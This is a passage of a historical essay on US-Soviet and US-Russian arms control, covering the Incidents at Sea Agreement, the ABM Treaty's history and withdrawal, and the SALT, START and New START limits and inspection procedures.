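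The American delegates turned down the lavish entertainment outside Moscow. Their hosts were hurt and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan's administration kept the social program just as plain. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 it saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in the Virginia suburbs. The two governments could show their displeasure through the social program while the admirals kept working. According to the abstract of Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, the meetings were by then the only direct contact between the two militaries, and the officers also used them to raise other concerns.

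On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out," and said that they stopped. At the 1984 review, an American admiral found the Soviet delegation conciliatory and open about what had happened.

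Politicians came closer to breaking the routine in 1985. On March 24 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered the Navy to drop all social events from that year's meeting in Washington, and the Soviets pulled out. *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from that summer, reported that he acted over the Navy's protests and without consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The Soviets had accepted meetings without social events earlier in the decade, so they were probably objecting to a public snub. The agreement stayed in force, and the admirals were meeting again by 1988.

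In 1988 the two navies collided in Soviet territorial waters, which the agreement did not cover. The Soviet Union claimed the right to restrict foreign warships passing through these waters, while the United States held that international law let them pass without permission. The American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* sailed close to Crimea in 1986 to assert the US position, and Moscow protested. When they did so again on February 12, 1988, two Soviet warships rammed them. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) has a photograph of the Soviet frigate *Bezzavetnyy* running alongside the *Yorktown* to force it away.

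The agreement did not cover the collision, but the admirals discussed it at their meeting that summer. A Soviet admiral called the American voyages unnecessarily provocative. Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American side, agreed and afterwards recommended that the United States back off. The meeting gave him a Soviet complaint to take back to Washington, where diplomats could act on it. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the two governments signed a shared interpretation of the law. The Soviet Union accepted the right of passage, and the United States acknowledged that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right off the Soviet coast.

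### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

The killing of Major Nicholson had shown that the armies had nothing like the naval agreement. On June 12, 1989, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, and the chief of the Soviet General Staff, General Mikhail Moiseyev, signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities in Moscow. It took effect on January 1, 1990.

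The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities covers four peacetime dangers: troops, ships or aircraft entering the other country's territory by accident or in an emergency; lasers used in ways that could injure people or damage equipment; dangerous interference with forces in jointly designated special caution areas; and harmful interference with command networks. If forces stray across a border, the commanders are to contact each other, using radio frequencies and signals listed in an annex, and settle the matter without force. A joint military commission reviews how the agreement is working.

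*Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime*, a University of Maryland paper, compares the 1972 and 1989 agreements and concludes that both sides carried them out largely successfully. But the 1989 agreement has been tested much less, because the American and Russian armies stopped meeting in Germany after the last Russian troops left in 1994. Neither government has announced leaving it, but there is little public record of it since then. The two navies still meet at sea and have regularly had complaints to discuss.

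### After Crimea

The Pentagon halted military contacts with Russia in March 2014, and Congress then barred cooperation between the two militaries. Moss writes that the naval reviews have had breaks of several years but does not date them. The navies were meeting again by June 2016. That April, two Russian Su-24 attack planes had repeatedly flown low over the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea. The chief of naval operations, Admiral John Richardson, told Stars and Stripes (2016) that the Americans had used the June meeting to call such behavior unhelpful and to warn that a slight miscalculation could cause a collision.

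The passes continued in 2017. In February an Su-24 flew within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. The delegations met again that July in Newport, Rhode Island, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017). In November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea.

The two navies met in July 2018 and July 2019, and skipped 2020 because of the pandemic. They met in Moscow on May 25, 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). Neither navy appears to have announced another meeting since, including in 2025 and 2026. They may have met without announcing it, but the Americans published a statement after each of the four meetings from 2017 to 2021, so the reviews have probably lapsed. The agreement is still legally in force,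 but if the reviews have lapsed, both sides are neglecting one of its main duties.

The two governments have handled recent encounters through other channels. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin telephoned his Russian counterpart. In January 2026 American forces chased a tanker under US sanctions, the *Marinera*, which had switched to the Russian flag during the pursuit. Russia reportedly sent a submarine to escort it and, according to CSIS's *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets*, made a rare diplomatic request that Washington call off the pursuit. The Americans seized the ship anyway (Aris 2026, *US seizes Russian tanker despite submarine escort stoking tensions*).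 The naval agreement would have helped little with the seizure itself, since the 1973 protocol protects civilian ships only from mock attacks.

Senior commanders resumed contact in February 2026 after Russian officers met General Alexus Grynkewich, the American commander in Europe, in Abu Dhabi. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted his command as saying that the channel would provide consistent contact while the parties worked toward peace in Ukraine. That purpose is broader than reviewing a year's close passes, although senior officers could use the channel for both.

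Russia still seems to value the 1972 model. In October 2026 the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that Denmark had declined to discuss a similar agreement, which Russia says it has repeatedly offered. The Russian embassy in Copenhagen noted that many NATO countries already have one. It complained of three dangerous approaches by Danish forces since August 2025, including one by a helicopter that it said came within ten meters of a Russian warship. In the latest approach, in September 2026, a Russian corvette fired two red flares toward a Danish helicopter. Moscow has an interest in portraying Denmark as reckless, but a government offering new agreements has little reason to leave the original 1972 agreement.

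### Did the agreement make the navies more careful?

The agreement's best-known label comes from "A Quiet Success for Arms Control," a 1985 article by the international security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones. Winkler's dissertation was similarly favorable, finding that the navy-to-navy channel did more than ordinary diplomacy to change how the two fleets behaved.

The incident counts only weakly support this. Pedrozo says incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect. His figures come from Eric McVadon, a retired admiral who wanted a similar agreement with China. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but the Federation of American Scientists, which quotes him, gives no number. According to Bogart (2018), Winkler's book lists more than 300 reportable incidents between 1972 and 2016, including some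 with China. That is about seven a year, far below 40, so the two counts must measure different things. Both are American, and McKinney criticizes Winkler for using almost no Russian sources, so the counts don't show how often the Soviets blamed the Americans.

Even if the drop in incidents was real, it could have had other causes. The Vietnam War, which had brought the two fleets close together, was ending for the United States. The U.S. Navy also shrank from more than 900 ships in 1968 to fewer than 600 by 1975, but most of that decline came before the agreement, so it cannot explain why incidents fell by more than half afterward. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, identify three conditions that led to the agreement: fear that an incident would escalate, growing similarity in how the two sides watched each other, and détente. Those conditions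 might have made both navies more careful even without an agreement.

But détente was over by 1980, and Lehman still reported fewer incidents. Particular cases are better evidence. Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped." The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. During the search for Flight 007, Soviet ships acted carelessly until the Americans protested. These accounts come from American officers, and Moscow had other reasons to avoid a new clash after killing 269 people. Still, they describe specific behavior that changed after specific complaints, which a general growth in caution explains less well.

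The same procedure has worked less well when one side wanted to frighten the other. China and the United States have had a maritime consultation agreement since 1998. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that they held this year's meeting in Shanghai in November. Redden and Saunders attribute the dangerous Chinese maneuvers of 2001 and 2009 to Beijing's wish to drive away American surveillance, and think the existing rules were adequate. Russian pilots in 2016 and 2017 may have had a similar aim. The U.S. Navy raised their close passes at the yearly meeting, as it had in the 1980s, but this time the passes continued.

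## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 to 2002

On May 26, 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow, a day after the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement there. The naval agreement governed how captains behaved but did not limit the size of either fleet, while the ABM Treaty barred each country from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles. The treaty lasted thirty years, until George W. Bush decided to build such a defense.

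### How a defense can add warheads

Limiting defensive interceptors could help prevent war because each side deterred the other by threatening to retaliate. Each wanted enough warheads to destroy the attacker even after a surprise attack, an ability that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called assured destruction. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) estimated that 400 American weapons landing on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry.

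Suppose a country wants to be able to land 400 warheads on its rival after a surprise attack, and expects that attack to destroy half its force. If the rival has no defenses, the country needs 800 warheads. If the rival builds interceptors that can each stop one warhead, the country must build two more warheads for every interceptor, because it expects to lose one of them in the attack.

| Rival's interceptors | Warheads that must survive the attack | Warheads to build |
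|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 800 |
| 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,800 |

The interceptors might miss most of the time, but a cautious planner has to assume they work. If the planner's country does nothing, it may no longer deter anyone, because the rival could destroy 400 of its 800 warheads on the ground and hope to stop the other 400 in flight. If the country instead adds up to 2,000 warheads, the rival cannot be sure they are only for retaliation and has a reason to add weapons of its own.

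In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, McNamara estimated how far a Soviet buildup could offset an American missile defense. A Soviet first strike in 1976 might kill 100 million Americans. A light defense, with extra interceptors around the 25 largest cities, would cut that to 15 million if Moscow did not react. If Moscow added 200 mobile missiles, the toll would rise to 90 million. The defense was projected to cost $9.9 billion, but McNamara expected the actual cost to be 50 to 100 percent higher.

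His cost comparison was less one-sided. If Soviet leaders thought that 22 million American deaths were enough to deter Washington, they could cancel out the defense by spending 25 cents for every dollar the Americans spent. If they wanted to be able to kill 66 million, they would have to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. So whether offense was cheaper than defense depended on how much destruction Soviet leaders thought they needed, which nobody in Washington knew.

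McNamara also saw that the argument did not apply to a country with few missiles. A limited system costing about $4 billion might prevent all American deaths in a Chinese attack if China had no more than 25 missiles. In the same 1967 speech, he announced a light defense mainly for that purpose. According to *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, a press report of the speech, he also warned that an enemy could defeat any system by sending more warheads than it had interceptors. The United States left the treaty 35 years later over the same issue of small and large arsenals. It wanted to stop a few missiles from a small country, and Russia worried about the effect on its own missiles.

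### Nixon's bargain

In 1969 Nixon proposed a missile defense system called Safeguard, with twelve sites, some of them protecting American missile silos. The Senate split evenly on it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) uses declassified records to show that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, saw the system as something to trade for limits on Soviet offensive missiles.

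In April 1970 the Americans proposed that each side defend only its capital. Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get money from Congress for more sites. But the Soviets were interested, and they confirmed this in August. This was awkward because Congress did not want to pay for interceptors around Washington. The Americans then argued for sites near missile fields, though Kissinger privately admitted he had "no military rationale" for them. Moscow also had doubts about its own system. The CIA noted in 1970 that the Soviets had cut back their plans for defending the capital, probably because they had realized that a determined attack could overwhelm the defense. By 1972, both governments gave up little by signing the treaty, because it banned nationwide defenses that neither could build well and that Congress did not want to fund.

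The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, each with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. Neither country could develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Nor could either deploy ABM systems abroad or give air-defense missiles the ability to stop long-range ballistic missiles. Each had to place new early-warning radars along the edge of its own territory, facing outward. Large radars take years to build, while factories can turn out interceptors fairly quickly, so a network of powerful radars in the interior would have been an early sign that a government was preparing a nationwide defense.

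In a 1974 protocol, Nixon and Brezhnev cut the number of sites each country was allowed from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose its missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut the site down in 1976 after a few months of operation.

The treaty had no end date and contained the usual clause allowing withdrawal on six months' notice. Each side monitored the other's compliance by satellite. The two sides could raise suspected violations and propose changes in a Standing Consultative Commission, and they were to review the treaty together every five years.

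The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. According to Lang (2017) in *SMDC History*, the two opponents, James Buckley and James Allen, called it immoral to give up a means of protecting Americans. Nixon's State Department (1972) told Congress that the United States could have grounds to withdraw if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. The five years ended in 1977 without such an agreement, but Jimmy Carter kept the United States in the treaty. That fall, the commission's first review found that the treaty was working and needed no amendment.

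### Did it restrain offense?

The United States had already reacted to a Soviet defense much as the argument predicts. McNamara's 1966 memorandum listed the American responses to the interceptors being built around Moscow, including Minuteman III, a new missile that would carry three warheads to separate targets. But after the treaty capped the Moscow system, the Americans kept the extra warheads and the Soviets added their own. The Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, signed the same day as the treaty, limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

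Critics go further. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a research group that favors missile defense, quotes a senior Soviet military official as saying the treaty seemed to have allowed a considerably larger Soviet offensive arsenal. On this view, Moscow no longer had to compete in a field where the Americans led, so it could spend the money on offensive missiles. The official's remark is a guess about what would have happened without the treaty, but the warhead counts do rule out the strongest claims for it. They better fit the more modest judgment in the National Security Archive's documentary history of the period, that the treaty prevented a race in defenses and may have slightly eased the race in offensive forces. Limiting defenses removed one reason for each side to build more offensive weapons, but neither side stopped building them.

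### The broad interpretation

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan called for research into defenses that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, included plans for weapons in orbit, which the treaty barred both countries from developing or testing. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty did not limit the development and testing of new technologies.

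Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test lasers in space and only required it to hold talks before deploying them. The treaty defines an ABM system as one that counters long-range missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the traditional reading, the word "currently" made the list an example, so the ban on space weapons covered lasers as well as rockets. Sofaer took the list as the full definition. He pointed to a separate agreed statement, in which the negotiators had said that if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared, the two sides would discuss specific limits on them. If the treaty already covered lasers, he reasoned, the negotiators would not have needed that statement.

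The text left some room for the broad reading. The State Department's 1972 letter to Nixon described the treaty as defining a system by its function, which supports the traditional reading, but the letter's passage on future technologies mentioned only a ban on deployment. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the broad reading was, if anything, more reasonable.

The history of the treaty's approval hurt Sofaer's argument much more. According to *The Treaty Power*, which Joseph Biden wrote with Ritch while chairing the Senate Judiciary Committee, Reagan's own administration had given Congress the traditional interpretation in its yearly arms control reports. Sofaer first claimed that testimony from 1972 supported him. When senators showed that it did not, he blamed young lawyers on his staff. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*,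 he concluded in a second study in 1987 that the treaty was ambiguous and that the Nixon administration had misled the Senate about it. He also argued that a president need not be bound by what an earlier administration had told senators.

This last claim alarmed the Senate more than the question of lasers, because it would have let any president rewrite any treaty after the Senate voted on it. Senator Sam Nunn published a rebuttal based on the negotiating record. He and Carl Levin then attached an amendment to the defense budget that blocked money for tests the traditional reading would forbid. Northern Star's *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing* gives the September 1987 vote as 58 to 38, mostly along party lines. When the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in May 1988, it added a condition, drafted by Biden, that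 presidents must interpret the treaty according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared when it was approved.

Reagan never carried out a test that relied on the broad reading, and he did not yet need to. An internal memorandum published by the State Department advised that the traditional reading was enough for the five-year, $26 billion research program, even if Congress funded it in full. It also recommended preserving the American complaint about a Soviet radar, a complaint that depended on holding Moscow strictly to the treaty. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

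### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites found the Soviets building a radar thirty stories high near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was far from any border and faced northeast across Soviet territory, so it broke the treaty's rule on early-warning radars. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) discusses a book in which two Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later explained the decision. The military needed to close a gap in its warning network. A legal site, near Norilsk in the Arctic, would have required building in brutal weather without roads or power. Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site and used space tracking as a cover story. Their account suggests that the violation was meant to save money, not to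 begin a nationwide defense. American officials could not have known this at the time, and the rule was meant to spare them from having to guess.

In an internal note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet party official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI. But at the August 1988 treaty review in Geneva, the Soviets still refused to dismantle it unconditionally. The Americans replied that new nuclear agreements would be impossible until they did, and that Washington might declare a material breach, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported. Moscow had offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, which would have limited Reagan's space weapons program to laboratory research.

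Mikhail Gorbachev gave way on the radar because he wanted a treaty reducing long-range weapons. At Jackson Hole in September 1989, Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union would dismantle it. A month later he admitted publicly that the radar was an "open violation" of the ABM Treaty and compared its size to the Egyptian pyramids (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Workers began taking it down in the spring of 1990.

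The official summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* credits the commission with settling every complaint the Americans raised, but the commission and the reviews made no progress on this one for six years. The treaty had made the violation easy to see and hard to defend, but Moscow corrected it only when it wanted something from Washington that it could not get otherwise.

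### Clinton tries to amend it

The treaty forbade giving missiles built for other purposes the ability to stop long-range missiles, but it did not say how fast an interceptor had to be, or what it had to hit, to fall under this ban. The gap mattered after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired short-range Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia and the United States began developing better defenses for troops in the field. American and Russian negotiators spent four years trying to define which defenses the treaty allowed.

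On September 26, 1997, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a set of agreements in New York. The agreements allowed a country to deploy land-based, sea-based or air-based interceptors flying at up to 3 kilometers a second, as long as it never tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometers a second or with a range over 3,500 kilometers. The same test limits applied to faster interceptors, which no party could base in space. Another document named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as successors to the Soviet Union under the treaty.

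Republicans in Congress objected. Spring (1997), in *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run*, had already accused Clinton of planning to change the treaty without the Senate's consent. That year the Senate required him to submit the document on successor states, but he never did, probably because he expected to lose the vote. The 1997 agreements never took effect.

The case for a national missile defense was growing stronger. In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The following March the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a bill making it US policy to deploy a national defense against limited missile attack as soon as technology allowed, and Clinton signed it in July 1999. The United States could not carry out the law without changing or leaving the treaty, though the law did not mention leaving it. Clinton asked Russia to accept an amendment allowing 100 interceptors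 in Alaska. Vladimir Putin refused, and in September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

### Bush leaves

George W. Bush wanted to end the treaty rather than amend it. Burr reports that Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, complained that almost any test that was not ground-based would break the treaty. The Pentagon planned to put interceptors at Fort Greely, Alaska, and to run tests using radars not built for missile defense, which its own lawyers thought the treaty prohibited. In the fall of 2001, press reports suggested a deal in which Moscow would allow more testing and leave the treaty in place for the time being, but the White House still meant to end it eventually.

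On December 13, 2001, Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. He argued that the treaty belonged to the Cold War, that Russia was no longer an enemy, and that the September 11 attacks had shown that the main danger came from terrorists and hostile states, some of which were seeking long-range missiles. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long had the means to overcome missile defenses (PBS, 2001). His answer was consistent with McNamara's calculations, since a small defense could not stop a Russian attack.

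The treaty ended on June 13, 2002, when the withdrawal took effect. Two days earlier, Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other members of the House had sued, arguing in *Kucinich v. Bush* that Bush needed the consent of Congress to withdraw. Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December. He found that the 32 members had suffered no personal injury and could not sue on behalf of Congress as a whole, which had taken no action. Like Justice Rehnquist in the Taiwan case, he considered it a political question.

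### What followed

The withdrawal did not set off the new arms race that its opponents had predicted. In May 2002, during the six-month notice period, Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, and both countries went on cutting their deployed warheads for more than a decade. Ten years later, a commentary in The Washington Times (2012) noted that the withdrawal had not led to disaster.

On June 14, 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The Duma had tied that treaty to American approval of the 1997 agreements, which the Senate had never considered, so START II was probably already lost. But the withdrawal removed any chance of saving it, and Russia kept its heaviest multiple-warhead missiles. Bush's plan to put interceptors in Poland, which the ABM Treaty would also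 have barred, later helped kill the joint warning center in Moscow.

The stronger evidence for the critics came in March 2018, when Putin presented a series of new weapons, including a maneuvering glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. All three would go around or under interceptors. He said that Russia had developed them because the United States had left the treaty, and that Washington had refused to listen. Leaders often blame their rivals for their own weapons, and Soviet engineers were already working on gliders in the 1980s. But that work was partly a response to Reagan's missile defense program, so it also supports the idea that defenses provoke offense.

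When Putin gave his speech, the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which had hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. They were no threat to Russia's arsenal of about 1,500 deployed warheads. Russia was preparing for what the United States might build next, as the planner in the worked example does.

Supporters of the withdrawal were right about North Korea, which first tested an intercontinental-range missile in 2017. It is less clear that the United States had to leave the treaty to prepare for that threat. The 44 interceptors it deployed are fewer than half the number Clinton had asked Russia to accept. The withdrawal made more difference to other programs. In November 2020, for example, an American destroyer shot down a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile, a test the treaty would have banned.

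In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a defense against missiles of every kind, including those of Russia and China. The program, called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in space that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning (Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026)). That May, Russia and China jointly called it deeply destabilizing. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office estimated a system meeting the order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, while the Pentagon's figure was $185 billion over ten. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said it would now focus first on attacks by smaller hostile states and surprise strikes on American leaders.

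A second stage, due by 2035, would rely on technologies such as directed energy. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027. But Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in September that the extra $18 billion Trump wants for 2027 was unlikely to pass, and Guetlein had warned that without more money the effort would probably end (Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026)). If Golden Dome shrinks to the first stage, it will resemble the limited defense of 1999. The treaty was meant to remove the incentive to add warheads, and Russia and China will have that incentive if Congress pays for the rest.

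### Could better drafting have saved it?

Some of the treaty's troubles came from its wording. A definition that plainly included future technologies would have prevented the 1985 dispute, and a speed limit for interceptors would have avoided four years of talks in the 1990s. But the treaty survived both disputes, so clearer wording would not have prevented the withdrawal.

Stricter withdrawal terms might have delayed Bush. If the Senate had made its approval of the treaty conditional on a vote of Congress before any withdrawal, he would have needed a majority in both houses. He could probably have won one, since 97 senators had voted for national missile defense in 1999 and only 32 House members went to court to defend the treaty. A five-year notice period would have kept the treaty in force until late 2006, when Bush was still in office.

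More flexible limits would probably have had the best chance of saving the treaty. It banned even small defenses of national territory, although the argument behind it applied only to large ones. A cap of 100 interceptors, placed anywhere, would have allowed the US defense against North Korea without weakening Russia's ability to retaliate. Clinton proposed roughly that, but Putin refused because he feared that the radars for 100 interceptors could later guide a thousand. Bush then also wanted freedom to test at sea and in space. A cap might have held for the twenty years in which the United States deployed 44 interceptors on land. It would not have allowed a defense in orbit, which needs far more than 100 interceptors because most of the satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment.

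## Limits on long-range nuclear weapons, from SALT to the end of New START

The ABM Treaty had no expiry date, so George W. Bush had to send Moscow a letter to end it. The six agreements on offensive weapons, meaning the missiles and bombers that could reach the other country, all had expiry dates. Each was supposed to last until the two governments negotiated something better, but only the Moscow Treaty had a successor in force before it expired.

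| Agreement | Main limits | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Freeze on land-based missile launchers (about 1,054 US, 1,618 Soviet); up to 710 US and 950 Soviet launchers on submarines | Satellites |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Satellites |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads each | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections |
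| START II, 1993 | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads each; no land-based missiles with several warheads | START I's system, with additions |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each | Nothing of its own |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections |

The warhead figures are not strictly comparable, because the treaties used different rules for counting.

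### SALT I and SALT II

The Interim Agreement mostly froze what already existed. Neither side could start building new missile silos after July 1, 1972, and each could add submarine launchers only by retiring older ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces the text, which relied on satellites to verify compliance and barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites.

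The SALT I Interim Agreement had two large gaps. First, it did not limit the number of warheads per missile, partly because of bad timing. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the talks started a year late, and during that year the United States successfully tested its multiple-warhead missiles, which the negotiators then left unrestricted. Second, the two sides failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the Americans issued a statement of their own definition. Moscow never accepted it and went on to deploy the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced. Critics in Washington called this cheating, although the Soviets had not agreed to the American definition.

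The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers partly because it left out bombers, in which the Americans were well ahead. Many in Congress still disliked the unequal numbers, and when Congress approved the agreement, it asked Nixon to seek equal ones next time. Equal totals became a main American aim when the SALT II talks opened in November 1972, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (2021).

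Those talks were still going when the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977. Shortly before, each government announced that it would keep respecting the limits as long as the other did. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Ratification was already in doubt in the Senate when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. Carter then asked the senators to postpone their vote, which never took place.

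Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II as fatally flawed, but he kept to its limits as long as the Soviets did the same. In 1985 he had an older missile submarine dismantled so that a new one would not put the United States over a limit in the treaty, which it had never ratified. In May 1986, citing Soviet violations, he announced that he would stop observing the limits. That November the Air Force fitted cruise missiles to one more B-52 bomber than SALT II allowed. Informal observance of the treaty had lasted about seven years, two years longer than the Interim Agreement's legal term.

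No limit on long-range offensive weapons had legal force from October 1977 until START I took effect in December 1994, so a common claim about 2026 needs correcting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) calls New START's expiry the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, acknowledges that Rose Gottemoeller objects when he says something similar. During those seventeen years, the two governments had the ABM Treaty and, for about half that time, each other's promises to observe limits on offensive weapons.

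### START I, START II and the Moscow Treaty

START I was the first of these agreements to require deep cuts. George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union broke up and left its long-range weapons in four countries. The treaty could not take effect until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give theirs up, which took until December 1994. Its text, posted by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, gave the parties seven years from then to reach the limits, and they met the deadline.

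START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, which SALT had allowed, but a dispute over missile defense kept the treaty from coming into force.

George W. Bush saw little need for a treaty between two friendly countries, but Vladimir Putin wanted something binding. The compromise was the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which was under 500 words long. It required each side to have no more than 2,200 deployed warheads on December 31, 2012, but it expired that same day, so in principle either side could have exceeded the limit afterward. It contained no definitions or inspections, and the two governments relied on START I for both, although START I was due to expire three years before the Moscow Treaty.

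When that date came in December 2009, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had not finished negotiating a replacement. They could have extended START I for five years, but both governments found it cumbersome and wanted a simpler treaty. Lewis (2026) recalls in *The 700 Club* that the White House proposed a short political pledge not to build beyond the old limits in the meantime. Moscow refused, partly because Russian law allowed foreign inspectors in only under a ratified treaty. The presidents instead promised to keep working in the spirit of START I, and the inspectors went home.

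Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on April 8, 2010. The Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2019). It entered into force on February 5, 2011, after fourteen months without inspections.

### What New START limited and how an inspection worked

New START limited each side to 1,550 warheads ready for use and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. A third limit, of 800, also counted launchers and bombers that were not deployed, so that neither side could keep a large stock of empty silos and quickly fill them.

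New START (State Department, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010) counted the actual number of warheads on each missile but counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. It did so because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers. But a B-52 can carry up to twenty cruise missiles, so a country could have 1,550 warheads under the treaty's count and be able to deliver several hundred more. The treaty also set no limit on warheads in storage or on missile defenses, which TASS, the Russian state news agency, listed among the treaty's gaps when it expired.

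New START allowed each side eighteen inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. To inspect a missile base, a side had to give notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at least 32 hours before its team of up to ten people landed. The team leader named the base only after arriving, and the host then had an hour to stop moving missiles in or out. Officers at the base told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The crew opened its nose and covered the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the shapes under the covers. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

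Inspectors checked one missile out of hundreds at a time, but they chose which one. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, the chance of missing the violation would have been 90 percent with one random check, about 35 percent with ten checks in a year, and about 12 percent with twenty checks over two years, so cheating on a scale that mattered would probably have been caught. Satellites and a serial number on every missile made cheating even harder.

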